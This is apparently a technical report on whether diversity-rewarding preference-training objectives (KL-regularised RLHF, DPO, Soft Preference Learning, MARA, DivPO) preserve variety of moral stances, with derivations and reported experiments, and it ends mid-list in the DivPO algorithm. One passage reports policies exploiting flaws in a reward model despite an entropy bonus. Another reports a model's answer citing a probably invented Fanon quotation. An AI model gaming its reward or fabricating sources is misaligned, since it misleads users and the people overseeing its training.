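# Training objectives that reward varied answers, and whether they preserve diversity of moral views

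## How preference training narrows a model's answers

A large language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. Each possible answer to a prompt therefore has some probability, and the model can answer the same question differently each time. Developers first train the model to continue a very large body of human text, then train it on judgements about which of its answers people prefer. This second stage, called preference training, makes the model more helpful and polite, but it also makes its answers more alike.

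Researchers have proposed several training objectives that reward variety along with quality. Some add a bonus for a spread-out distribution of answers or pick unusual good answers as training examples. Others train the model to give answers in proportion to their score, or multiply a score for quality by a score for difference. Most of the experiments concern stories, fictional personas and solutions to problems. Someone who asks a model about euthanasia or whistle-blowing may care more about variety in the positions and reasons it gives, and training that produces more varied stories or solutions does not guarantee this.

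In this report, the policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Mode collapse occurs when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one or a few kinds of answer.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the classic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems in mathematics or code. Lambert illustrates the overall change with the prompt "The president of the united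 states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only the first stage of training that precedes these steps, names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

The reward model starts from pairs. A rater sees two answers to one prompt, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the common Bradley-Terry model of such choices, which gives each answer a score r:

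P(rater prefers y₁) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means raters split evenly, and a gap of 0.1 means they split 52.5% to 47.5%. After developers fit the reward model to a set of comparisons, it can score answers that no person has read. It gives each answer a single number, so disagreement among raters is reflected only in the size of the gap.

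In the last step the developers adjust the policy π to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from the reference model π_ref, a fixed copy of the model that the developers save before this stage begins. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers, which equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak (2024) explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

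### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution. For every answer y,

π*(y) = (1/Z) π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging yields r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

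J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximiser. Training with a KL penalty therefore pulls the policy towards a target distribution that the reference model, the reward and β determine in advance.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same target but needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that when a rater compares two answers to one prompt, the β ln Z terms cancel, so the policy and the reference model alone determine the predicted choice. DPO trains on pairs of a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l by minimising

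−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). What the closed form implies about variety thus holds for DPO's ideal solution too.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and gives their odds:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Two answers may be equally likely under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5% to 47.5% split among raters.

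| β | Odds in favour of the better-scored answer | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | practically 100% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split. Any smaller value exaggerates the split, so if raters divide 80/20, the policy can end up giving the majority's answer almost every time.

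Developers often repeat preference training in rounds. The current model answers a set of prompts, a judge sorts its answers into chosen and rejected, and the next model trains on those pairs. *DIVE* (2025), a paper on this kind of self-training, warns that preference learning often reduces diversity and that the loss accumulates from round to round. The closed form explains why. If each round uses the previous model as its reference and reaches its optimum, and the rewards stay the same, the factor exp(gap/β) applies again in every round. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 then give the same 22,000 to 1 ratio as one round at β = 0.01. In experiments reported in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), standard methods raised the reward on creative tasks but often cut diversity sharply.

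When two answers receive equal rewards, the exponential becomes 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose that 1% of a reference model's answers support a minority view on eating meat, the other 99% support the majority view, and the reward model scores them all equally. After ideal training, the minority view still appears 1% of the time, whatever the value of β. For the two views to appear equally often, the minority answers would need a reward higher by β ln 99, or about 4.6β, which is 0.46 at β = 0.1.

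### Collapse as the correct solution

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use these odds to argue more generally that, under common settings, even a perfectly optimised policy has a single dominant mode. Other researchers had blamed the loss of variety on poor exploration or on the type of KL penalty. A single mode dominates when the penalty is weak and rewards differ, as in the lower rows of the table, or when rewards are equal but the reference model gives the answers very unequal probabilities. Unlimited computing power would not help in either case, since it would only bring the policy closer to a narrow target. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), keeps this conclusion.

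At intermediate values, β determines which answer is more probable. In one simulation, the likelier of two good answers under the reference model had a log-probability of −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, while the rarer one had a log-probability of −5.95 and a reward of 1.0. The two should be equally probable at β = 0.25/1.90, about 0.13, and the preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the formula, but answers with equal rewards still keep their relative odds from the reference model, although many researchers had expected the reversal to protect variety. Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus gives the same exponential dependence on reward as the original penalty.

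This contradicts an older view that the penalty preserves diversity. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that it maintains diversity and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". Korbak describes penalised training as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and says the penalty preserves the original model's diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, which relies on the optimum giving every answer a probability above zero.

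They all start from the same closed form but differ over what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. By that standard, a probability above zero is not enough, because an answer 10⁴³ times less likely than another will never appear in practice. Their case is therefore strong when rewards differ. When rewards are equal, "designed to collapse" is an overstatement, because the objective preserves whatever imbalance the reference model already had, and the narrowness comes from earlier training.

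Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target itself becomes broad. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds likeliest, the anchor z, and gives every good answer y the new reward

r(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

Among answers whose reward meets the threshold, those the reference model rarely gives get the largest bonus. In the closed-form solution, the term −ln π_ref(y) cancels the factor π_ref(y), so all these answers end up with the same probability. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

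In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs kept a nearly even split. A second test used Qwen3-1.7B and open-ended creative prompts, with ten answers to each. It compared MARA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the others sampled for the same prompt, and with the closely related RLOO.

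| Model | Variety of word sequences | Distance between embeddings | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent what a text means, so the middle column estimates difference in meaning. That difference fell below the untrained level for every method, while variety of wording rose. MARA does better in the last column, but the standard errors are about 0.25, so only the version with the reversed penalty stands out, and only slightly. MARA also scored higher on a second reward model not used in training. In drug design, it found somewhat more high-scoring molecules for the same budget (6,834 against 6,569 in one task), but their structures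 were not consistently more varied.

Moral questions would pose problems for MARA that these tests could not reveal. Because MARA equalises individual answers rather than positions, a position with many good phrasings would still crowd out one with few. Where no fixed standard of correctness exists, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards, so a view that raters like slightly less can miss the bonus. The algorithm also can't reward a view that doesn't appear in the sample. The creative test drew five answers per prompt during training, and a view with a 1% share would appear in about one in twenty such batches.

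### Narrowing beyond the optimum

In the experiment with 1 and 2, both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum of the training objective would have kept the base model's odds between them. Unless those odds were already extreme, training narrowed the answers more than the objective required.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that could do this. They analyse training that follows the gradient of average reward, with no KL penalty, for a model that chooses directly among a set of outcomes. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

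pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Let two good answers have equal rewards and probabilities of 60% and 1%, with worse answers making up the rest. Their advantages are equal, but the push on the common answer is 60 times as large, because the model samples it 60 times as often. Its lead keeps growing for as long as any worse answers remain. Sinha and colleagues accept that a KL penalty opposes this pressure, though they add that developers must tune it with care. The 1% view in the earlier example is therefore safe at the optimum and may still lose ground on the way there. A paper by Gai and colleagues, which *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises, finds that training with the penalty on checkable problems also amplifies the base model's imbalance among correct answers.

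Dymetman adds that a model's own limits can narrow its answers. When a checker marks answers simply right or wrong, the ideal policy is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the right ones kept in their original proportions. A real network can usually only approximate that distribution. Dymetman compares two candidates in a toy problem with three right answers and two wrong ones. The first is right 93% of the time, and moving 7% of its probability would make it match the ideal. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer, and matching the ideal would require moving 54%. Once β is small enough, the objective ranks the second above the first. Lowering β further pushes an imperfect model to concentrate on fewer and fewer of the right answers.

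Other stages of training also remove variety, often more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through each stage on 15 tasks, measuring the embedding distance among 16 answers to each prompt. In the "Think" version, which learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models, supervised training on examples removed 62% of the base model's variety. DPO removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. The "Instruct" version, trained on more mixed examples, lost 38% in supervised training, 23 points in DPO and 5 in reinforcement learning. Both versions kept little more than a third of the original variety. Versions that skipped supervised training and DPO kept 93% on average but were much less accurate. Since the reference model for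 preference training normally comes from supervised training, a minority view may have shrunk to 1% of the model's answers before any rater compared two of them.

### Four kinds of variety

So far, "variety" has sometimes meant different wording and sometimes different meaning. Moral questions require finer distinctions. Suppose a nurse discovers a colleague's medication error, which harmed nobody, and the colleague asks her to keep quiet. Should she report it? The four answers below are invented for illustration.

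- A: "Yes, report it. Other patients could get hurt if the ward never learns how this happened."
- B: "She ought to tell her manager, since until staff understand the mistake somebody else may come to harm."
- C: "Yes, report it. She owes her patients the truth, even if nothing good comes of telling it."
- D: "No, don't report it. Other patients could get hurt if nurses learn that mistakes get them punished."

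Lexical variety means that answers use different words, which is almost the only way A and B differ. Semantic variety means that answers differ in meaning, as measured by an embedding or a classifier or judged by a reader. C and D both differ from A in meaning, but so would an answer that repeated A and added advice on which form to fill in. Stance variety means that answers take different positions on a contested question, and only D takes a different position from the rest. Variety of moral reasoning means that answers base their verdicts on different considerations and principles. A and C agree that the nurse should report the error, but A's reason is the consequences for patients and C's is a duty of honesty. A and D share many of the same words and the same concern for patients' safety, but reach opposite verdicts.

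Lexical and semantic variety can move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 write stories, the Think version's lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the same version lost 78% of its semantic variety. A separate classifier, which judges whether one text contradicts another, still found contradictions among its answers, but the researchers could not tell whether these came from a real plurality of positions or from incoherence. They caution that a model could score high on measures of output variety even after losing whole viewpoints.

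### Entropy of answers and entropy of stances

Entropy makes the point exact. The Shannon entropy H of a distribution is the average of −ln p over its outcomes, and for n equally likely outcomes it equals ln n. Let Y be the answer and S the stance it takes, and suppose that every answer takes exactly one stance. The probability of an answer is then the probability of its stance times the probability of that wording given the stance. Taking −ln turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives the chain rule:

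H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y | S)

The entropy of answers equals the entropy of stances plus the average entropy of wording within a stance.

An objective that rewards total entropy can score a model higher after it loses a stance. Suppose that, before training, a model gives two stances equally often, each in two equally likely wordings. Its four equally likely answers have an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39, half of which comes from the stances. After training, it gives only one stance, in 16 equally likely wordings, and its entropy is ln 16, about 2.77. The total has doubled, while the entropy of stances has dropped from ln 2 to zero.

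Moral reasoning adds a further term. If R is the reason that an answer gives, and each answer gives just one, then

H(Y) = H(S) + H(R | S) + H(Y | S, R)

A model that gives one verdict with four reasons, each worded four ways, has the same entropy (ln 16) as a model that gives one verdict with one reason worded 16 ways.

The KL penalty does not distinguish these terms either. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the negative of the KL divergence into the policy's entropy and the average log-probability of its answers under the reference model, so every KL penalty includes an entropy bonus on whole answers. In answers of ordinary length, wording can easily account for most of this entropy. A question with two sides allows at most ln 2, or 0.69, nats of stance entropy. If each token of a 200-token answer contributes only 0.1 nats, the answer has 20 nats of entropy.

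## Soft Preference Learning: a separate bonus for entropy

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, with a penalty on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Both parts have the same weight, β, so a developer who lowers β to make the policy follow the raters more closely also weakens the entropy bonus. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) introduces Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives each part its own weight.

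Their motivation is partly political. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. They argue that a model that chose the minimum wage 99% of the time would fail to represent the other 45%.

### Splitting the penalty

In symbols, the two parts are

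KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is the average of −ln π_ref(y) over the policy's answers. SPL weights the entropy by α and the cross-entropy by β, so the policy maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. Raising α increases the reward for variety without tying the policy more closely to the reference model.

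The optimum follows by the same steps as for the ordinary objective. All three terms are averages over the policy's answers, so

J(π) = E[r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − α ln π(y)]

Now define a distribution π* by

π*(y) = (1/Z) π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) = α ln π*(y) + α ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

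J(π) = α ln Z − α KL(π ‖ π*)

As before, this is largest only when π equals π*, for any positive α. Slocum and colleagues state the same formula, although the reference term has the wrong sign in several lines of the derivation in their appendix.

As with DPO, comparing two answers cancels Z, which gives a loss for pairs of a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

−ln σ( α ln[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β ln[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] )

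This is DPO's loss with one coefficient changed. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) derive the same loss in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, with the ratio α/β as a single setting.

Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Schuurmans (2026), in *Soft Preference Optimization*, describe a related method that dates from 2024. Their preference loss is

−(1/α) ln( π(y_w)^α / [π(y_w)^α + π(y_l)^α] )

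which equals SPL's loss with β = 0, divided by α. On its own it leads to a policy proportional to exp(r/α). They bring in the reference model through a separate KL penalty, which they estimate on answers that the policy itself generates. DPO applies the reference model only to answers in the preference data, and Sharifnassab and colleagues warn that the policy can then shift a long way on everything else. SPL's loss has the same limitation.

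### An 80/20 division among raters

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and the reference model gives the two equally often. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two answers' rewards then differ by ln 4, and the optimal policy favours the majority's answer by 4^(1/α) to 1. With β = 0.1, a typical value, this gives the following results:

| α | α/β | Odds for the majority's answer | Share of the minority's answer |
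|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (DPO) | about 1,050,000 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | about 297,000 to 1 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 1 | 20% |

At α = 1, the policy gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation. Doubling the entropy bonus from DPO's level would raise the frequency of the minority's answer from about one in a million to only one in a thousand.

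A developer could also reach 4 to 1 by setting β = 1 in ordinary training, since the reference model in this example gives both answers equal probability. The separate weights matter when the reference model favours one answer. Suppose it favours the majority's answer by 99 to 1. Ordinary training at β = 1 multiplies those odds by 4, which leaves the minority's answer with 0.25%. SPL at α = 1 and β = 0.1 first reduces the 99 to 99^0.1, about 1.6, and then multiplies by 4, so the minority's answer gets 14%.

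The exponent on the reference model also helps a rare answer that raters like as much as a common one. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies the split objective to programming, derives the size of the boost each answer gets. When α exceeds β, the rarer of two equally liked answers gets the larger boost. At α/β = 2, the view that ordinary training leaves at 1% would rise to 9%, if each view had a single wording.

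All of this applies to individual answers, but a moral position can usually be worded in many ways. Suppose the majority's view has one wording and the minority's view has three. Raters prefer the majority's answer to each of the minority's answers 80% of the time, and have no preference among the minority's three. At α = 1, with a reference model that gives every answer equal probability, the four answers get weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1, so the majority's view appears 57% of the time. If the minority's view had 16 wordings, the majority's view would appear only 20% of the time.

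Slocum and colleagues extend their result to many answers by assuming that a single set of rewards also predicts what share of people would rank each answer first. That assumption fails when some answers are near-duplicates. People who hold the minority's view would divide their first choices among its wordings, so their total would stay at 20%, but the total predicted from the fitted rewards would grow with each added wording. Proportional representation at α = 1 therefore applies to answers, and extends to stances only when each stance has about the same number of wordings.

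### When disagreement is noise

Matching the raters makes sense only if they really disagree. If everyone thought one answer was better but raters clicked the wrong button 20% of the time, the comparisons would look the same as before, and a model trained at α = 1 would give the worse answer 20% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the set of human comparisons used in the paper's chat experiments, and the paper cites work that attributes much of this disagreement to random error. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such noise may explain why quality falls at large α. A smaller α then acts like a majority vote, which filters out mistakes along with minority opinions. They found that SPL works best between DPO's setting and α = 1, so they recommend less than full proportional representation in practice.

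They also want to keep some of the variation they describe as noise. A person with no strong preference between two synonyms will choose one at random, and a model that always picks the same one loses variety without improving quality.

Other evidence weakens the idea that disagreement is mostly error. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, sorts the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and finds that most cases come from factors such as vague tasks or the style of the answers. Raters who prefer different answer lengths, for example, disagree sincerely, but not about ethics.

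SPL does not distinguish between these causes. Since α is the same for every prompt, a value high enough to preserve a real division over euthanasia would also preserve variation caused by mistakes or taste on other prompts. Developers who wanted to protect only moral disagreement would have to identify it separately and adjust α for the prompts where it occurs.

### Temperature for whole answers

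SPL's optimum has a simple relation to DPO's. For the same β and the same rewards,

π_SPL(y) ∝ π_DPO(y)^(β/α)

Slocum and colleagues therefore call α/β a global temperature. Ordinary temperature, which users can adjust when they sample from a model, works token by token. At temperature t, the sampler raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/t, rescales the results to add up to one, picks a token, and repeats. Global temperature raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales only once.

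Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that these procedures differ. They study the opposite case, where the power sharpens a distribution, and show that applying it to whole answers favours opening tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of how concentrated the continuations are. Flattening reverses the effect, favouring openings with many unlikely continuations.

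Global temperature can change how often a model takes each stance. Suppose a model answers a moral question "Yes" half the time, always in the same words, and "No" half the time, in 25 equally likely wordings. Token-level temperature leaves the opening word at 50/50. At a global temperature of 2, the "Yes" answer gets a weight of √0.5, or 0.71, and the "No" answers together get 25 × √0.02, or 3.54, so "Yes" falls from 50% to 17%. The entropy of whole answers rises, which the objective rewards, but the entropy of stances drops.

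Slocum and colleagues consider it an advantage that global temperature, unlike token-level temperature, keeps all answers in the same order of probability. That order holds in this example, where the "Yes" answer is still the most likely single answer because each "No" wording has only 3.3%. But keeping the order of answers does not preserve the balance between positions.

A more obvious drawback of token-level temperature is that high settings produce gibberish. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, report that of the 152,064 tokens available to the model Qwen2.5-7B, fewer than five typically have a probability above one in a million. Each of the others is nearly impossible, but there are so many that their combined probability can matter. If 150,000 unsuitable tokens each had a probability of 10⁻⁸, and one sensible token had the remainder,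 the sampler would choose an unsuitable token 0.15% of the time at temperature 1 and about 22% of the time at temperature 1.4. A single unsuitable token can make the rest of the answer incoherent.

### Smaller bonuses for exploration

Entropy bonuses are older than SPL and have a different purpose in most reinforcement learning. Developers add them to keep a model from settling on one approach too early in training. They usually sum or average the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step of an answer, and they expect that entropy to fall as the model learns.

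These bonuses are small. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with a bonus on the average entropy per token. Entropy did not explode with a coefficient of 0.001, but at 0.005 it exploded by the 40th training step. The distribution became almost uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the model's solutions became largely meaningless strings. SPL's α in the experiments below runs from 0.1 to 1.1, roughly a hundred to a thousand times the safe coefficient, although rewards in the two settings may have different scales.

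The coefficient is hard to choose because the range between too weak and too strong is narrow. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, warns that a small bonus fails to prevent collapse and a large one adds too much randomness. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports little gain from ordinary entropy bonuses in language models and attributes this to the enormous number of possible responses.

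Researchers have responded by targeting the bonus more carefully. Jiang and colleagues apply it only to plausible tokens, and only where the model is most uncertain, often at words such as "Once" or "Then" that set the direction of an argument. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a majority vote from 49.2% with the ordinary bonus to 54.6%. For each training prompt, Hu and colleagues have the model write half of its answers to the plain prompt and half to the same prompt with a random number from 1 to 10 added. They reward varied answers to the plain prompt and confident answers to the numbered one, so that whole solutions differ from one another while each stays coherent. Producing a range of clearly argued moral positions would need the same combination of variety and coherence, but both papers measure success on problems with checkable answers.

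SPL uses a much larger weight without producing mostly gibberish, likely because of its training data. Its loss only adjusts the odds between pairs of readable answers, so training never directly rewards gibberish. The closed form alone cannot explain this, because flattening the distribution over whole answers also favours nonsensical answers, which vastly outnumber sensible ones. In fact, if each token were independent of the others, global and token-level temperature would be identical.

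Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, provide indirect support for this. They trained small Pythia models to summarise text, using an entropy bonus and no reference term, on answers the models generated during training. The 1-billion-parameter model did well only at a low learning rate, where it did about as well without the bonus. Another model judged every version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model to be worse than before this training. Entropy rose in the runs that went wrong, so the bonus did not stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a fixed dataset gives offline methods a stability that training on fresh answers lacks. SPL also keeps the cross-entropy term, which their experiment removed.

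### Experiments with Mistral-7B

For the main comparison of variety and quality, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF. They kept β at 0.1 and trained versions with α/β between 1 and 11. Each version gave 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts. They compared these versions with a DPO model at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and with the same DPO model at higher temperatures under sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens.

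The experiments measured quality by performance on a chatbot benchmark, the score from a separate reward model, and how likely the answers were under the reference model. They measured variety by the distance between embeddings and by another language model's (GPT-4o-mini's) ratings of how far answers disagreed logically and how much their content differed. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, and beat every sampling rule in six.

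Two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative illustrate the difference. The DPO model tended to reuse the name Dr. Amelia, and at temperature 1.4 its text broke into fragments of code and foreign characters. SPL at α/β = 2 varied the names and relationships, and its stories stayed readable, though they were sometimes confused.

The rating of logical disagreement comes closest to measuring variety of stance, but GPT-4o-mini was instructed to judge "logical frameworks or conclusions" together. Two answers that reach the same verdict for different reasons could score the same as two that reach opposite verdicts. The prompts were also general chat requests, most of which may not have involved a contested question.

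The second experiment tested problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues started from another version of Mistral-7B, trained it on a different preference dataset, and had it answer each problem up to 128 times. A problem counted as solved if any answer was correct. The table gives the percentage solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers sorted these problems by how many attempts an existing model needed to solve them.

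| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| Medium, 1 attempt | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| Easy, 128 attempts | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

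On GSM8K, SPL beats DPO by almost ten percentage points on hard problems with many attempts, but does worse everywhere else. The gain also depends on a narrow choice of α, since at α/β = 1.2 SPL does worse than DPO on the same hard problems. On the hard part of MATH, a set of competition problems, that higher setting did better than DPO, solving 31.9% against 28.0%. With min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less likely than the most likely one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems.

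Variety helps here because repeating a wrong solution is useless. Between 30% and 40% of the DPO model's 128 solutions duplicated earlier ones, and SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. Omura and colleagues found a similar pattern with the same loss. Raising α/β to 1.1 helped on programming problems only when the model had more than 100 attempts. Setting it slightly below 1 gave somewhat better average scores for single answers, though the gains were partly within the variation between training runs.

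Such gains require far less variety than minority views would need, because a hard problem counts as solved if any of 128 answers is correct, whereas someone who asks about euthanasia usually reads one answer. At α/β = 1.1, the setting that helped most on GSM8K, an answer that 20% of raters prefer would appear about three times in a million.

The third experiment measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. On two multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. SPL models with a higher α/β were better calibrated than even the original model, with accuracy similar to DPO's. These results support the claim that ordinary preference training exaggerates small preferences. The experiment does not test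 whether a model's confidence matches the distribution of human opinion, because the questions have correct answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey at the start of their paper, but they did not compare their models with a real survey of that kind.

### The Political Compass test

In their appendix, the researchers tested stance directly, using 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire about economic and social views. One statement was "People are ultimately divided more by class than by nationality". They compared DPO at ordinary temperature, DPO at a token temperature of 1.4, and SPL at α/β = 2. Each model wrote 32 free-form responses to each statement. GPT-4o-mini rated every response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 32 scores for each statement.

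For the median statement, SPL's scores were more spread out than those of ordinary DPO and about as spread out as those of DPO at a token temperature of 1.4. The entropy bonus on whole answers therefore widened the range of positions on contested questions as well as the range of wordings. SPL's advantage over high-temperature DPO in this test was coherence, since the high-temperature DPO responses often broke down into meaningless text, while the SPL responses in the published samples stayed readable.

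Some of the measured spread may come from the scoring. The scale has no neutral point, so GPT-4o-mini had to place even a balanced response on one side. The DPO sample about class and nationality argues that both divide people and interact with each other, and it received a 2 (disagree). The high-temperature sample on the same statement breaks down into fragments and received a 4 (strongly agree). If gibberish can receive any score, it raises the standard deviation without adding a position.

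The standard deviation also cannot show whether a model matches a population. If two models use only the scores 2 and 3, and one agrees with a statement in 80% of its responses while the other disagrees in 80%, their standard deviations are the same. Slocum and colleagues report no human answers for comparison. Their theory also predicts a mismatch at α/β = 2, where a view that 20% of raters prefer should appear in about 0.1% of answers if the reference model is neutral. A higher standard deviation at that setting could come from flattening the reference model's preferences as easily as from reflecting the raters' preferences.

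The researchers also didn't measure the reasons behind each position. A model could support a statement in half of its responses and oppose it in the other half, always giving the same argument for and the same argument against. It would score as highly as a model that drew on fairness, loyalty, rights and consequences.

The published samples also raise doubts about how well the responses support their positions. The SPL response to the statement about class agrees with it and cites a sentence supposedly from page 34 of Frantz Fanon's *Black Skin, White Masks*, a book about racism and colonialism. The quotation, that every civilisation rests on a "superficial class", is probably invented. It is barely intelligible and does not support the conclusion the response draws from it. GPT-4o-mini scored the response 3 (agree) because it had to judge only the level of agreement.

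The other published statement is "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". In response, the SPL and ordinary DPO samples both recommend loyalty combined with criticism, and both received a 2. Neither one sample from each model nor the standard deviation can show how often SPL would defend unconditional loyalty.

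## DivPO and DIVE: choosing unusual good answers as preferred examples

DivPO, the method in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keeps the DPO loss and changes the training pairs, whereas Soft Preference Learning changes only the loss. Developers who build pairs with a reward model often choose the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead chooses a good but unusual answer and rejects a poor and common one.

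### The algorithm

For each training prompt, DivPO takes six steps:

1. Sample N answers from the model.
2. Score every answer with a reward model or a rule.
3. Use a threshold ρ to form a good set and a poor set. If the scores run from r_min to r_max, the good set holds answers scoring at least r_max − ρ(r_max − r_min), and the poor set holds answers scoring at most r_min + ρ(r_max − r_min).
4. Take the most unusual answer in the good set as the chosen answer.
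5. Take the most common answer in the poor set as the rejected answer.
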